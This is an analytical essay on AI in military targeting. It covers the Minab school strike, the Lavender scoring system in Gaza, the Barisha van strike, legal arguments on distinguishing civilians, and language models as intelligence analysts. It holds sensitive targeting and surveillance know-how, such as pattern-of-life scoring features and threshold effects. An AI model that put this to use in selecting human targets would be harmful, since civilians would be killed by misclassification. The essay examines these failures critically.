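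Human Rights Watch (2026) dated the conversion from about 40 satellite images taken over the past 25 years. Between February and September 2016, an inner wall was built separating the school from the rest of the compound, and an entrance without a security post was opened onto the street. Two watchtowers less than 50 metres from the building disappeared that year. By August 2017, the courtyard had football pitch markings. Torpey (2026), describing a Bloomberg investigation in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that the school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

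Saturday is a school day in Iran. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 that morning, teachers telephoned parents and asked them to collect their children. A satellite image from 10.23 shows the school intact. A teacher who survived put the first explosion at about 11.16 and the second less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found that the first missile hit the lower floor. Children had gone upstairs by the time the second hit, and many of them were killed there. Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026).

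Sources differ on the death toll. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175. In April the local prosecutor reduced the Iranian figure to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The UN mission's figure is at least 156.

Human Rights Watch found that munitions had directly struck at least eight structures across the compound, several through small round holes in the roof, which pointed to accurate guided weapons rather than a stray one. One was a clinic that the Guard's navy had opened in January 2025. Its sign faced the main road, and someone posted a photograph of it on Google Maps in February 2026. The school may therefore not have been the only building that had changed since the Americans first catalogued the compound, though Human Rights Watch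 couldn't establish what the Guard was using each part for.

The United States has not accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." A general from outside Centcom submitted the Pentagon's inquiry in April, but the Pentagon has not published it. Most public information about failures inside the military comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN, the Associated Press and other news organisations. Their accounts agree on the main points, but outsiders cannot check them against the inquiry.

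### A correction that never reached the target database

American databases kept listing the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. An American official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school; other accounts mention only changes to the site. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike.

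That official database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The Decoder adds that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but no one updated its entry.

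The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, two or three years after the conversion. The wall and separate entrance would have been there by then, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The age of the imagery would then be only part of the explanation. The label "Revolutionary Guard facility" was older than the imagery, and a reviewer who began with the label may have mistaken the playground for a courtyard inside a base.

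Centcom officers used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to create the coordinates for the strike, according to a New York Times report cited by Middle East Eye. Centcom's target file therefore relied on the agency's record and was not a second source. The analyst's 2019 note could have been one, and it would have contradicted the agency's record.

### Bypassed warnings and the pace of targeting

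Commanders had a further chance to catch the error, because the databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources attributed this to "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets and repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old intelligence.

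American doctrine also includes an optional step, called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting.

American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said that this pace left less time for additional confirmation. The rush may explain why commanders bypassed a warning shortly before the war, but it doesn't explain why the entry had been wrong for nine years. A naval base doesn't move, and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that preparation for the attacks had taken months and in some cases years.

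Staff had put the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had relied too heavily on the software. Some users expected it to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why. This differs a little from ordinary automation bias, because these users seem to have relied on a check that Maven never made.

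Fewer people were left to make the check. The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 per cent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people department-wide, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. Another reviewer with the same file might also have missed the school, but these teams were responsible for asking who else might be in a building.

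Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. That settles the question of contractual duty, but not whether a platform that recommends targets should show its users how old the supporting evidence is, or whether anyone had told the users what the platform didn't check.

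The review after the strike was also incomplete. Within a week, staff had finished the first two stages of the damage assessment, which covered basic questions such as whether the missiles had hit and damaged the intended target. By early July, commanders had not ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually at the Defense Intelligence Agency, go through all the relevant images and intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the Pentagon's inquiry was meant to replace this stage. Cohen's other sources said that both could have happened at once, and that Centcom had restricted access to the inquiry's interviews, which could have helped officers still choosing targets in Iran to avoid similar mistakes.

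### The UN mission's finding

In its report of 17 September 2026 (A/HRC/63/61), the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which ruled out an errant missile or damage from a strike on the base next door. The United States had therefore aimed at a civilian building, and the legal dispute is about what the people responsible knew.

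The mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond mere negligence". In its view, the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. The mission made these findings without the Pentagon's inquiry or any American reply to its requests for information. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as citing civil society organisations that considered failures of verification, including reliance on outdated intelligence, the most likely cause.

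Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness that the crime requires. Human Rights Watch describes recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk of causing prohibited harm.

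The bypassed warnings therefore matter legally as well as technically. A commander who dismisses a warning that a record is old knows that the record may be wrong. At the assumed rate of 3 per cent a year, a ten-year-old entry has about a one in four chance of having changed. The risk of hitting a school is much smaller, because only a few of the changed sites would have become schools. But across a list of 1,000 targets, it is almost certain that some strike will hit a civilian building. It is hard to say whether the law should consider the risk for each target or for the whole list, and the answer could decide whether bypassing such a warning counts as reckless.

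Some lawyers who are critical of the American campaign found the mission's reasoning thin. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes that reasoning, though its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes in the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, summarises the finding as a reckless failure to verify targets and thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission's report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it.

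### Machine, data and human failures

The failure in the data is the best established. The official entry was wrong, and the correction was in a system that the target developers didn't use. If the entry had been right, or the developers had used that system, the school would probably have come off the list. Military experts told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that staff remove any target they identify as a school.

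People caused or tolerated much of this. Officials had left the databases unconnected for years, reviewers had looked at the building without correcting its entry, and commanders had set the warnings aside. Leaders had also cut the staff who might have objected.

The machines' faults are harder to identify. The missiles were accurate, and the databases issued their warnings. There is no published report that a detector misclassified the school as a barracks, or that Maven contained the analyst's note but failed to use it. If Maven contained only the old entry and documents derived from it, it had no contradiction to detect. However, it did recommend a target based on an outdated record, which was a design weakness regardless of who was responsible for it under the contract. A program that accounted for the dates of its evidence could have ranked the site lower or left it unranked until someone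 supplied a new image.

Accounts also conflict on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model incorporated into Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents. Albergotti adds that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and that the Minab compound was probably on a list people had compiled over decades.

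Albergotti argued in March that people were to blame, and that AI would be unlikely to make the same error because software can compare old and new images and read far more public material than a human team. Bloomberg's later findings about reliance on Maven complicate that argument without refuting it. Relying on Maven was a human mistake, but it could not have happened if Maven had not been in use. An AI system also avoids the error only if somebody gives it current images and tells it to compare them. According to Albergotti, reviewers would normally have asked for such a comparison if they had noticed an anomaly. The out-of-date file gave them little reason to notice one.

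The case does not fit neatly with the claim that computers process information while people apply knowledge to it. A person applied the necessary knowledge in 2019, but the computer systems failed to pass it on. The systems did pass on a warning in 2026, but the people with authority to act on it did not use it.

### Checking targets against public maps

An automatic check against public maps would be simple to build. For each set of coordinates, a program would search for schools, clinics, mosques and shops within a set distance and hold the target for review if it found any. Some targeting experts have suggested such a check, using services like Google Maps. The check would very probably have flagged the Minab school if the map listed it in the right place at the time. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings.

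Bayes' rule can estimate how much a map listing should change a reviewer's confidence in an old record. Take the illustrative ten-year-old record again, and suppose for simplicity that every changed site has become civilian. The odds that the site is still military are 74 to 26, or about 2.8 to 1. If a map is 50 times as likely to show a school at a place that has become civilian as at a working military site, a school listing reduces those odds to about 1 to 18, and the chance that the old label is still right falls from 74 per cent to about 5 per cent. The 50 is also an assumption, but even with a ratio of 10, the label would be more likely wrong than right.

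The check would take some time, because many military sites are in towns and have a shop or a school nearby. If it flagged 150 of 1,000 targets and an analyst needed half an hour to resolve each flag, the work would take 75 hours, which ten analysts could do in a day. That is a small burden for a list that took years to prepare.

The check would also have limits. Public maps are incomplete, so a program must not treat a missing listing as proof that there is no school. An enemy who learned of the check could add a false school to a map to protect a launcher. A listing should therefore lead to a fresh look at the site, but not decide by itself whether the site is a school. At Minab, a new satellite image would have shown the wall, the street entrance and the pitch.

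It is less certain that a flag would have saved the school than that the program would have raised one, because commanders had already bypassed warnings about old intelligence. A warning that there is a school at the target's coordinates is more specific than a warning that the record is ten years old, and harder to dismiss when hundreds of other targets carry the same age warning. But a person in a hurry can click past either. The check would protect civilians more reliably if the system blocked the target's release until a named officer had looked at a current image and recorded a decision, much like the hard limits in Gillespie's design.

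The changes made since the strike go partly in this direction. Palantir added functions that recheck the underlying intelligence, look for anything that would disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which also draws on Bloomberg, reports that Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. The software now helps analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Centcom now uses more public information in targeting and has tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

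Nobody has published test results for the new functions, so it is not known how many outdated records they miss or how many false flags they raise. Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. If it flags a barracks that has become a school, a person must change the official entry, and at Minab nobody had done so in the seven years after the analyst's note.

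## Inferring who people are and what they intend

A person's legal status can change without any visible sign, unlike the site at Minab, where satellites could photograph the wall and football pitch that came with the school. A man carrying a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman, a farmer guarding his sheep or a fighter about to surrender, and the law treats these cases differently. A detector that correctly labelled him "person, rifle" would not establish whether it is lawful to shoot him.

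### What the law asks about a person

According to *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), civilians lose their protection from direct attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Taking a direct part means being specifically involved in the warring parties' collective use of means and methods of injuring the enemy, not just contributing to the general conduct of the war. A baker who sells bread to soldiers therefore remains protected. A farmer who fires a mortar on Monday night loses his protection while he does it. He ordinarily has it back when he is ploughing on Tuesday, unless he belongs to an armed group as a fighter, which drone video of him ploughing would not show.

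Fighters can also gain protection. The law forbids attacks on anyone who should be recognised as *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because he is a prisoner, has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or is too badly hurt or ill to defend himself. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that distinguishing fighters from other people requires working out their intentions, which machines can't do. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that the law puts the burden on the person surrendering, who must lay down his arms and either raise his hands, show a white flag or call out. The article argues that machines can reliably recognise these gestures, as well as uniforms. It adds that in a war between regular armies, much of the fighting is against equipment, where the main task is to recognise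 a tank or an ammunition depot.

That answer is good for uniformed armies in open country, if the sensor can resolve the gesture. In a drone image with five-centimetre pixels, a raised arm is about 12 pixels long. The answer is much weaker where fighters wear ordinary clothes, which is why the article distinguishes those conflicts from wars between uniformed armies.

The article also relies on the Rendulic Rule, which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. Under it, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench may be expected to notice that an enemy is unconscious, while a helicopter crew may not. Better surveillance could therefore make the law more demanding, because a commander who can call up a week of video of a house has more information available than one who can't.

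### From routine behaviour to a list of suspects

When intelligence staff can't determine a person's status from clothing and gestures, they look at behaviour over time. They start with people they already believe to be fighters and turn each person's records into features, which are measurable facts such as who is in a phone's contact list. A program learns which features are more common among these people than in the rest of the population, then scores everyone else by how similar they are to the group. An officer sets a threshold, and the software lists everyone who scores above it.

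A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, gives examples of such features, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). None of these is a hostile act. *Targeting people* (2019), by the campaign group Article 36, uses the term "proxy indicators" for the shapes, features and gestures that stand in for human beings in a weapon's sensors. Phone habits are similar proxies for hostility.

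A trait used as a stand-in for being a fighter can become less informative just when the army starts to rely on it. Suppose one adult in 50 in a district is a fighter. Before the war, 40 per cent of fighters and 4 per cent of other adults share a chat group with a known militant, a likelihood ratio of 10. Recent changes of phone are three times as common among fighters (60 per cent against 20), and changes of address twice as common (50 per cent against 25). If the three traits are independent within each group, someone with all of them has a 55 per cent chance of being a fighter (odds of 60 to 49).

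Once the bombing begins, civilians lose their phones, share them and flee their homes. Soon 60 per cent of civilians have a new phone and 50 per cent a new address, the same shares as among fighters. These two features no longer help an analyst distinguish fighters from civilians, and the chance that someone with all three features is a fighter falls to 17 per cent. A program that still uses the pre-war figures will put that chance at 55 per cent, and will give this score to six times as many civilians as before the bombing. An Israeli intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Palestinians change phones all the time in war.

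The labels used in training can be wrong as well. Someone can inspect a vehicle to check whether it is a launcher, but the label "fighter" usually records what an intelligence service believed. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a presentation that the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 gave in February 2023, and identified the method it described as "positive unlabelled learning". The training data contain some people whom staff have marked as militants and a much larger number of unmarked people. The unmarked group includes both civilians and undiscovered fighters, so the data contain no confirmed civilians.

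This method can work if the marked fighters are a random sample of all fighters, which is a strict condition. A program trained to tell marked people from unmarked ones will then still rank everyone correctly, but its scores will be too low by a constant factor. For example, if staff have marked one fighter in five, people whose features give them a 50 per cent chance of being a fighter will score 10 per cent, and engineers can correct this by multiplying the scores by five.

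Intelligence services, however, are more likely to know about fighters who hold rank, talk on the phone a lot or associate with someone already under watch. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior members of Hamas, the group that governed Gaza. The system then had to find those junior members, and the examples it learned from may have represented them poorly.

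### What is known about Lavender

+972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call revealed the Lavender system in April 2024. Their account relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the Gaza war. The officers said Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

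About two weeks into the war, by this account, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found it 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then approved its sweeping use. That figure is a precision, so if it held for all 37,000 people, Lavender marked about 3,700 of them in error. The size of the sample adds a little uncertainty. With 300 people in it, the true error rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. (The 37,000 were people marked as potential targets. How many of them the army attacked is unknown.)

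A larger uncertainty is what the staff counted as correct. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. The program would have learned to treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy. A test that used the same loose definition would have counted a rescue worker on the list as correct.

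The threshold also changed. One officer said that attacks used a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that the broader definition at times included police officers and civil defence staff. Lowering a threshold adds people who are, on average, less likely to be fighters than those already on the list. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 highest-rated people are wrongly identified as fighters, as are 4,000 of the next 10,000. A check of the original list would find an error rate of 10%, but the rate for the extended list would be 25%.

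The officers said they didn't have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why Lavender had chosen someone. For suspected junior militants, their only check on identity was that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and that hearing a voice was enough to tell. This check could catch a woman using a militant's phone but not another man, and the same officer said the most common mistake was that the militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Other errors involved militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people whose phone had once belonged to a militant.

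Some of the officers defended the practice. One said that nobody has time in war to investigate every junior militant, so the army accepts the machine's margin of error. Another trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The UK Ministry of Defence has made a similar point, that a robot cannot hate. But people set the machine's threshold, and some of them described a mood of revenge.

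The Israeli military rejected the account in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military denied using any AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people eligible for attack, and said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions.

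The denial is hard to reconcile with the February 2023 presentation, which described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. Both sides may be accurate about the amount of checking, because the military cited its directives and the officers described their practice. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that targeting procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders, so six officers may not have seen all the procedures in use.

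The officers' accounts are also not fully consistent. Some said that Lavender's lists were approved about two weeks into the war, while another said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used its digital tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The reported error rate and review time rest on insiders' testimony, and no outsider has measured either.

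Human Rights Watch's legal objection is that the law presumes people are civilians, and a system that rates a whole population for suspicion replaces that presumption with its own. This objection doesn't depend on the exact error rate. A similarity score could still be a reasonable way to decide whom an analyst should investigate next. A wrong lead wastes only some of the analyst's time, so the threshold for a lead can be far lower than for an attack.

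### The van at Barisha

Pattern-of-life analysis can use months of records, but soldiers sometimes have to infer what strangers intend within seconds. American forces had to do this near the Syrian village of Barisha on the night of 26 October 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The vehicle that Maven detected and people had missed was a van on the road there. Most of the American surveillance was trained on Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres away. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the ground commander called in the attack after Maven detected the van. Maven's part in the raid became public only this year, in Manson's book.

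Barakat Ahmad Barakat, the only survivor, told NPR (2023) that he and two friends had been working at an olive press and that the friends were driving him home by the shortest route. He said the three of them knew nothing of Baghdadi or the raid. The strikes killed his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and took off his right arm. Relatives told NPR (2020) that the two men were cousins who ran a van service.

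American forces had some reason for alarm. According to the military's own report, as described in NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), gunmen had fired on American troops, and the van then passed the same spot and drove towards other troops further down the road. An aircraft fired warning shots about 50 feet (15 metres) in front of the van, then attacked when it kept going.

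A spokesman for US Central Command said that a normal driver would have stopped and turned around, but that the driver of the van in the Baghdadi raid accelerated. According to Airwars, he added that the men then ran towards the compound without raising their hands. They never opened fire, and the military found no evidence that they were armed. Its 14-page review nevertheless concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians, because the men had shown "hostile intent" by ignoring warning shots. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* points out that those shots came only seconds before the strike. At 40 kilometres an hour, a van covers 15 metres in less than 1.5 seconds.

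Bayes' rule shows how such an inference can go wrong even when every step is correct. Suppose a program has to explain why a van keeps moving after warning shots, and its designers have given it two possible explanations, fighters joining the battle and a car bomb. The figures below are invented. The last column shows the results when the designers add a third explanation, local people going home. Locals drive nine in ten of the vehicles on this road, and they fail to stop half the time because they have so little time to react.

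| Explanation | Chance before the shots | Chance of driving on | Result with two explanations | Result with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters joining the battle | 7% | 80% | 67% | 11% |
| Car bomb | 3% | 90% | 33% | 5% |
| Local people going home | 90% | 50% | not listed | 84% |

The program's list has only two explanations for the van, fighters or a car bomb, and both are hostile. It therefore puts the probability that the van is hostile at 100%, and no further evidence can change this. A better camera would shift the percentages between the two explanations, but farm workers would stay at zero because they aren't on the list.

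The full list also shows that driving on after the warning is stronger evidence of hostility when drivers have more time to react. If local drivers had 20 seconds and only 5 per cent of them drove on, the chance that the van was hostile would rise from 16 to 65 per cent.

This illustration does not describe Maven's design. In the published accounts, Maven detected a vehicle and people concluded that it was hostile. They could in principle have drawn on local knowledge, including the fact that the olive harvest falls in autumn, and the reviewers had far longer than a few seconds to do so. People, as well as programs, can therefore overlook an innocent explanation. A program could even help by suggesting such explanations to a commander, if its designers had thought to include them.

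Designers could also add an entry for "something else", which would stop the program from reaching certainty. But someone would have to estimate how often drivers who fit that entry keep going after warning shots, which is difficult without knowing what the entry covers.

### Suchman's and Winter's arguments

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, argues that no list of this kind can be complete. In her account, a military rule such as "attack only combatants" doesn't describe all the situations in which it applies. Soldiers can follow it because they can recognise whether its conditions hold in the situation at hand, an ability that armed forces call situational awareness. But a machine's designers must specify the conditions for each action unambiguously.

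She adds that the law can't supply that specification. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and the 1949 convention calls for common sense. Neither can be translated into "a recognition algorithm". Opponents also work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave.

Suchman supports this with a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas drew in the 1980s, when the United States was planning a computerised missile defence. Engineers can test whether software carries out its specification, but that doesn't show whether the specification fits the conditions the software will be used in. Testing that requires repeated trials in realistic conditions, which she considers impossible for complex weapons with deadly effects. She concludes that the problem is probably unsolvable and that states should ban weapons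 that select and attack people without human intervention.

Winter (2020), a law lecturer at Newcastle University, accepts in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* that machines may now surpass people at observation and recognition. He argues that distinction also takes judgement based on situational awareness, where machines remain far more limited, and that using autonomous weapons at the current level of technology would therefore be unlawful. This claim is narrower than Suchman's, which is meant to hold even if the technology improves. Winter's concession on recognition was generous, given how badly detectors can do in unfamiliar scenes.

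*The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges the broader group of arguments to which Suchman's belongs, including the claim that machines can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding. On a view like this, compliance depends on whether the weapon attacks the right people, regardless of how it identifies them.

### Whether learned systems escape the problem

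Suchman's requirement that designers specify every condition applies much better to hand-written software than to neural networks. Detectors find launchers without a written definition of one, and a network could in principle learn to distinguish fighters from civilians using labelled examples. The lack of a legal definition that a programmer could use is therefore not a decisive obstacle.

She anticipated this reply in a footnote, writing that learning algorithms still depend on data in specified formats and can't draw on an open-ended range of input. A network that accepts only phone records, for example, can't use the fact that it is harvest time. Her objection held for most systems in 2016 but is weaker against models that accept any text or picture. Whether those models have the background knowledge that was missing at Barisha needs to be tested separately.

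DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has acknowledged the gap but treated it as closable. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) describes a 2022 DARPA programme to combine statistical learning with explicit reasoning for tasks including pattern-of-life analysis. The call for proposals attributed the continuing need for human feedback to limits in how machines represent knowledge. The paper is sceptical, and cites a growing body of research that disputes whether patterns of life are a reliable basis for targeting.

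The labels are a harder problem. Learning from examples replaces a written definition with thousands of individual cases, and somebody has to decide how to label each one, so Suchman's problem of specification moves from the program's code to its training data. If the Pentagon added the Barisha case to a training set, it would label the van hostile, based on its official finding. A network trained on many such records would learn to reproduce the military's classifications, including its mistakes, and would score well when tested against more of the same records.

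How hard it is to label data reliably depends on what the system has to recognise. Armies can film their own soldiers in uniform, lying wounded or raising their hands, and know what each picture shows. They can use this footage to build and test a surrender detector, and could refuse to field a weapon without one. Direct participation in hostilities by people in ordinary clothes is much harder to label, because the truth often comes out late or never.

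Armies could reduce the problem by using outside investigators' findings as labels and by running new software on old footage without acting on its output. Such trials would partly answer Suchman's objection that nobody can rehearse lethal decisions under real conditions. They would still cover only people whom somebody later identified, and after an air strike on a remote road there may be nobody left who can identify the dead.

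Suchman gives no error rate for human soldiers, so her argument can't show that they do better. She acknowledges that the judgement is becoming harder for them too, as fighters abandon uniforms and automation leaves less time to assess a situation. She also treats situational awareness as something people and equipment have or lack together, depending on how an armed force arranges them. On that view, adding a person doesn't automatically restore it. For example, an officer with 20 seconds and a recording of a man's voice has less information about him than the program had when it put him on the list.

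## Language models as intelligence analysts

The innocent explanation for the van at Barisha depended on knowing that men drive home from olive presses on autumn nights. Older software held few such everyday facts, because somebody had to enter each one. A language model has learned a vast number of them from its training text and can apply them to cases nobody foresaw. If it does so reliably, the claim that computers cannot apply knowledge is out of date.

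Intelligence services adopted language models early. By May 2024, according to Fortune (2024), thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA system that writes annotated summaries of unclassified material and answers follow-up questions. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) recounts American media reports that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and later against Iran. China's armed forces are also interested, and the security company Recorded Future (2025) has studied how they use such models in intelligence work, drawing on patents, procurement records and research papers.

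### How a model answers an intelligence question

Suppose an analyst asks a model to identify a long vehicle at a farm. The model can draw on its training, on documents and on images.

During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a word throughout an enormous collection of text, and a program adjusts the model's weights to make the right fragment more likely. Knowing something about irrigation makes it easier to predict the next word of a farming manual, so the weights come to encode such knowledge. But training ends on a certain date and normally excludes classified files.

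Retrieval fills some of the gap. Software splits stored reports into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. It converts the analyst's question in the same way and adds the passages with the most similar lists to the model's input. Another network cuts images into small patches and turns each patch into numbers that the model can process alongside words. Images are the weakest of the three sources for now, because general-purpose models have done poorly on overhead imagery.

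The model then writes its answer one fragment at a time. The same calculation produces facts from retrieved reports, facts from training and plausible guesses, and all three look alike on the screen. If none of the sources contains the answer, the model can still invent one and state it fluently. Engineers call these inventions hallucinations. In 2024 the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, advised treating such models as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up.

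A language model can also help gather missing information. Engineers let the model write a search query or a request for a new image, run the request, and add the result to the model's input before it continues. A request is more useful when its result would better distinguish between the possible explanations of the data.

Suppose the model gives a 20 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher, 70 per cent that it is an irrigation trailer and 10 per cent that it is a crane. Another photograph from the same angle would show a long vehicle in all three cases, so it would not change these probabilities. A thermal image taken at night could change them. If a launcher is warm on 70 per cent of nights because its crew runs a generator, and a trailer or crane is warm on 5 per cent, a warm vehicle would raise the chance of a launcher to 78 per cent and a cold one would lower it to 7 per cent.

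### Microsoft's test of medical diagnosis

The best evidence that models can work this way comes from medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which diagnoses patients in simulation. MAI-DxO starts with little information, decides what to ask and which tests to order, and revises its list of possible diseases after each result, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains. Most medical AI instead receives all the symptoms and test results at once.

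MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

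*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the setup that produced the result. A second model, the "gatekeeper", held the full case file and released a finding only when the doctor or machine specifically requested it. MAI-DxO was a single language model playing five roles in a simulated panel. One role kept a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updated their probabilities. Another chose the tests that would best distinguish those diseases. A third argued against the leading diagnosis and proposed tests that could refute it. The fourth monitored costs, and the fifth checked the panel's work for consistency.

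In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Without the panel, the underlying model, OpenAI's o3, focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis, at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, the same model's analysis covered from the start the poisons a patient might find inside a hospital. When asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it. A blood test confirmed this, and the total cost was $795.

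Over all the cases, o3 scored 78.6 per cent alone and 81.9 per cent with the panel, while the average cost of tests fell from $7,850 to $4,735. The model therefore already had most of the necessary knowledge, and the panel mainly improved how the model used it. Weaker models gained more from the panel. Nori and colleagues found that these models considered too few diseases, so they never ordered the tests that would have revealed the right one. The van example has the same mistake, because its list of explanations left out people going home.

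The system's results probably did not come only from published answers in its models' training data. The researchers set aside the 56 most recent cases until they had finished the design, and most of these had appeared after the models' training ended. The system did about as well on the 56 cases as on the rest.

MAI-DxO was therefore applying knowledge, and applied it better than the doctors in the comparison. Those doctors were generalists working alone, though, and a hospital would normally send such patients to specialists. Microsoft has not yet shown that the system improves the care of real patients, and plans a study at a Boston hospital. These reservations affect how far the system is ahead of doctors, but its performance still contradicts the claim that a computer can only process information.

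### What carries over to surveillance

The method transfers easily to intelligence analysis. An analyst's software can keep several explanations for a vehicle, look for the observation that best separates them, and assign one role to arguing that the target is civilian. It would economise on sensor time instead of the cost of tests.

MAI-DxO's accuracy on the hard cases doesn't transfer to intelligence analysis. Every patient in those cases was ill, so the researchers could not measure how often it diagnoses a disease in a healthy person. Most barns have no military use, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce more false alarms than correct identifications, as it did for the launcher detector.

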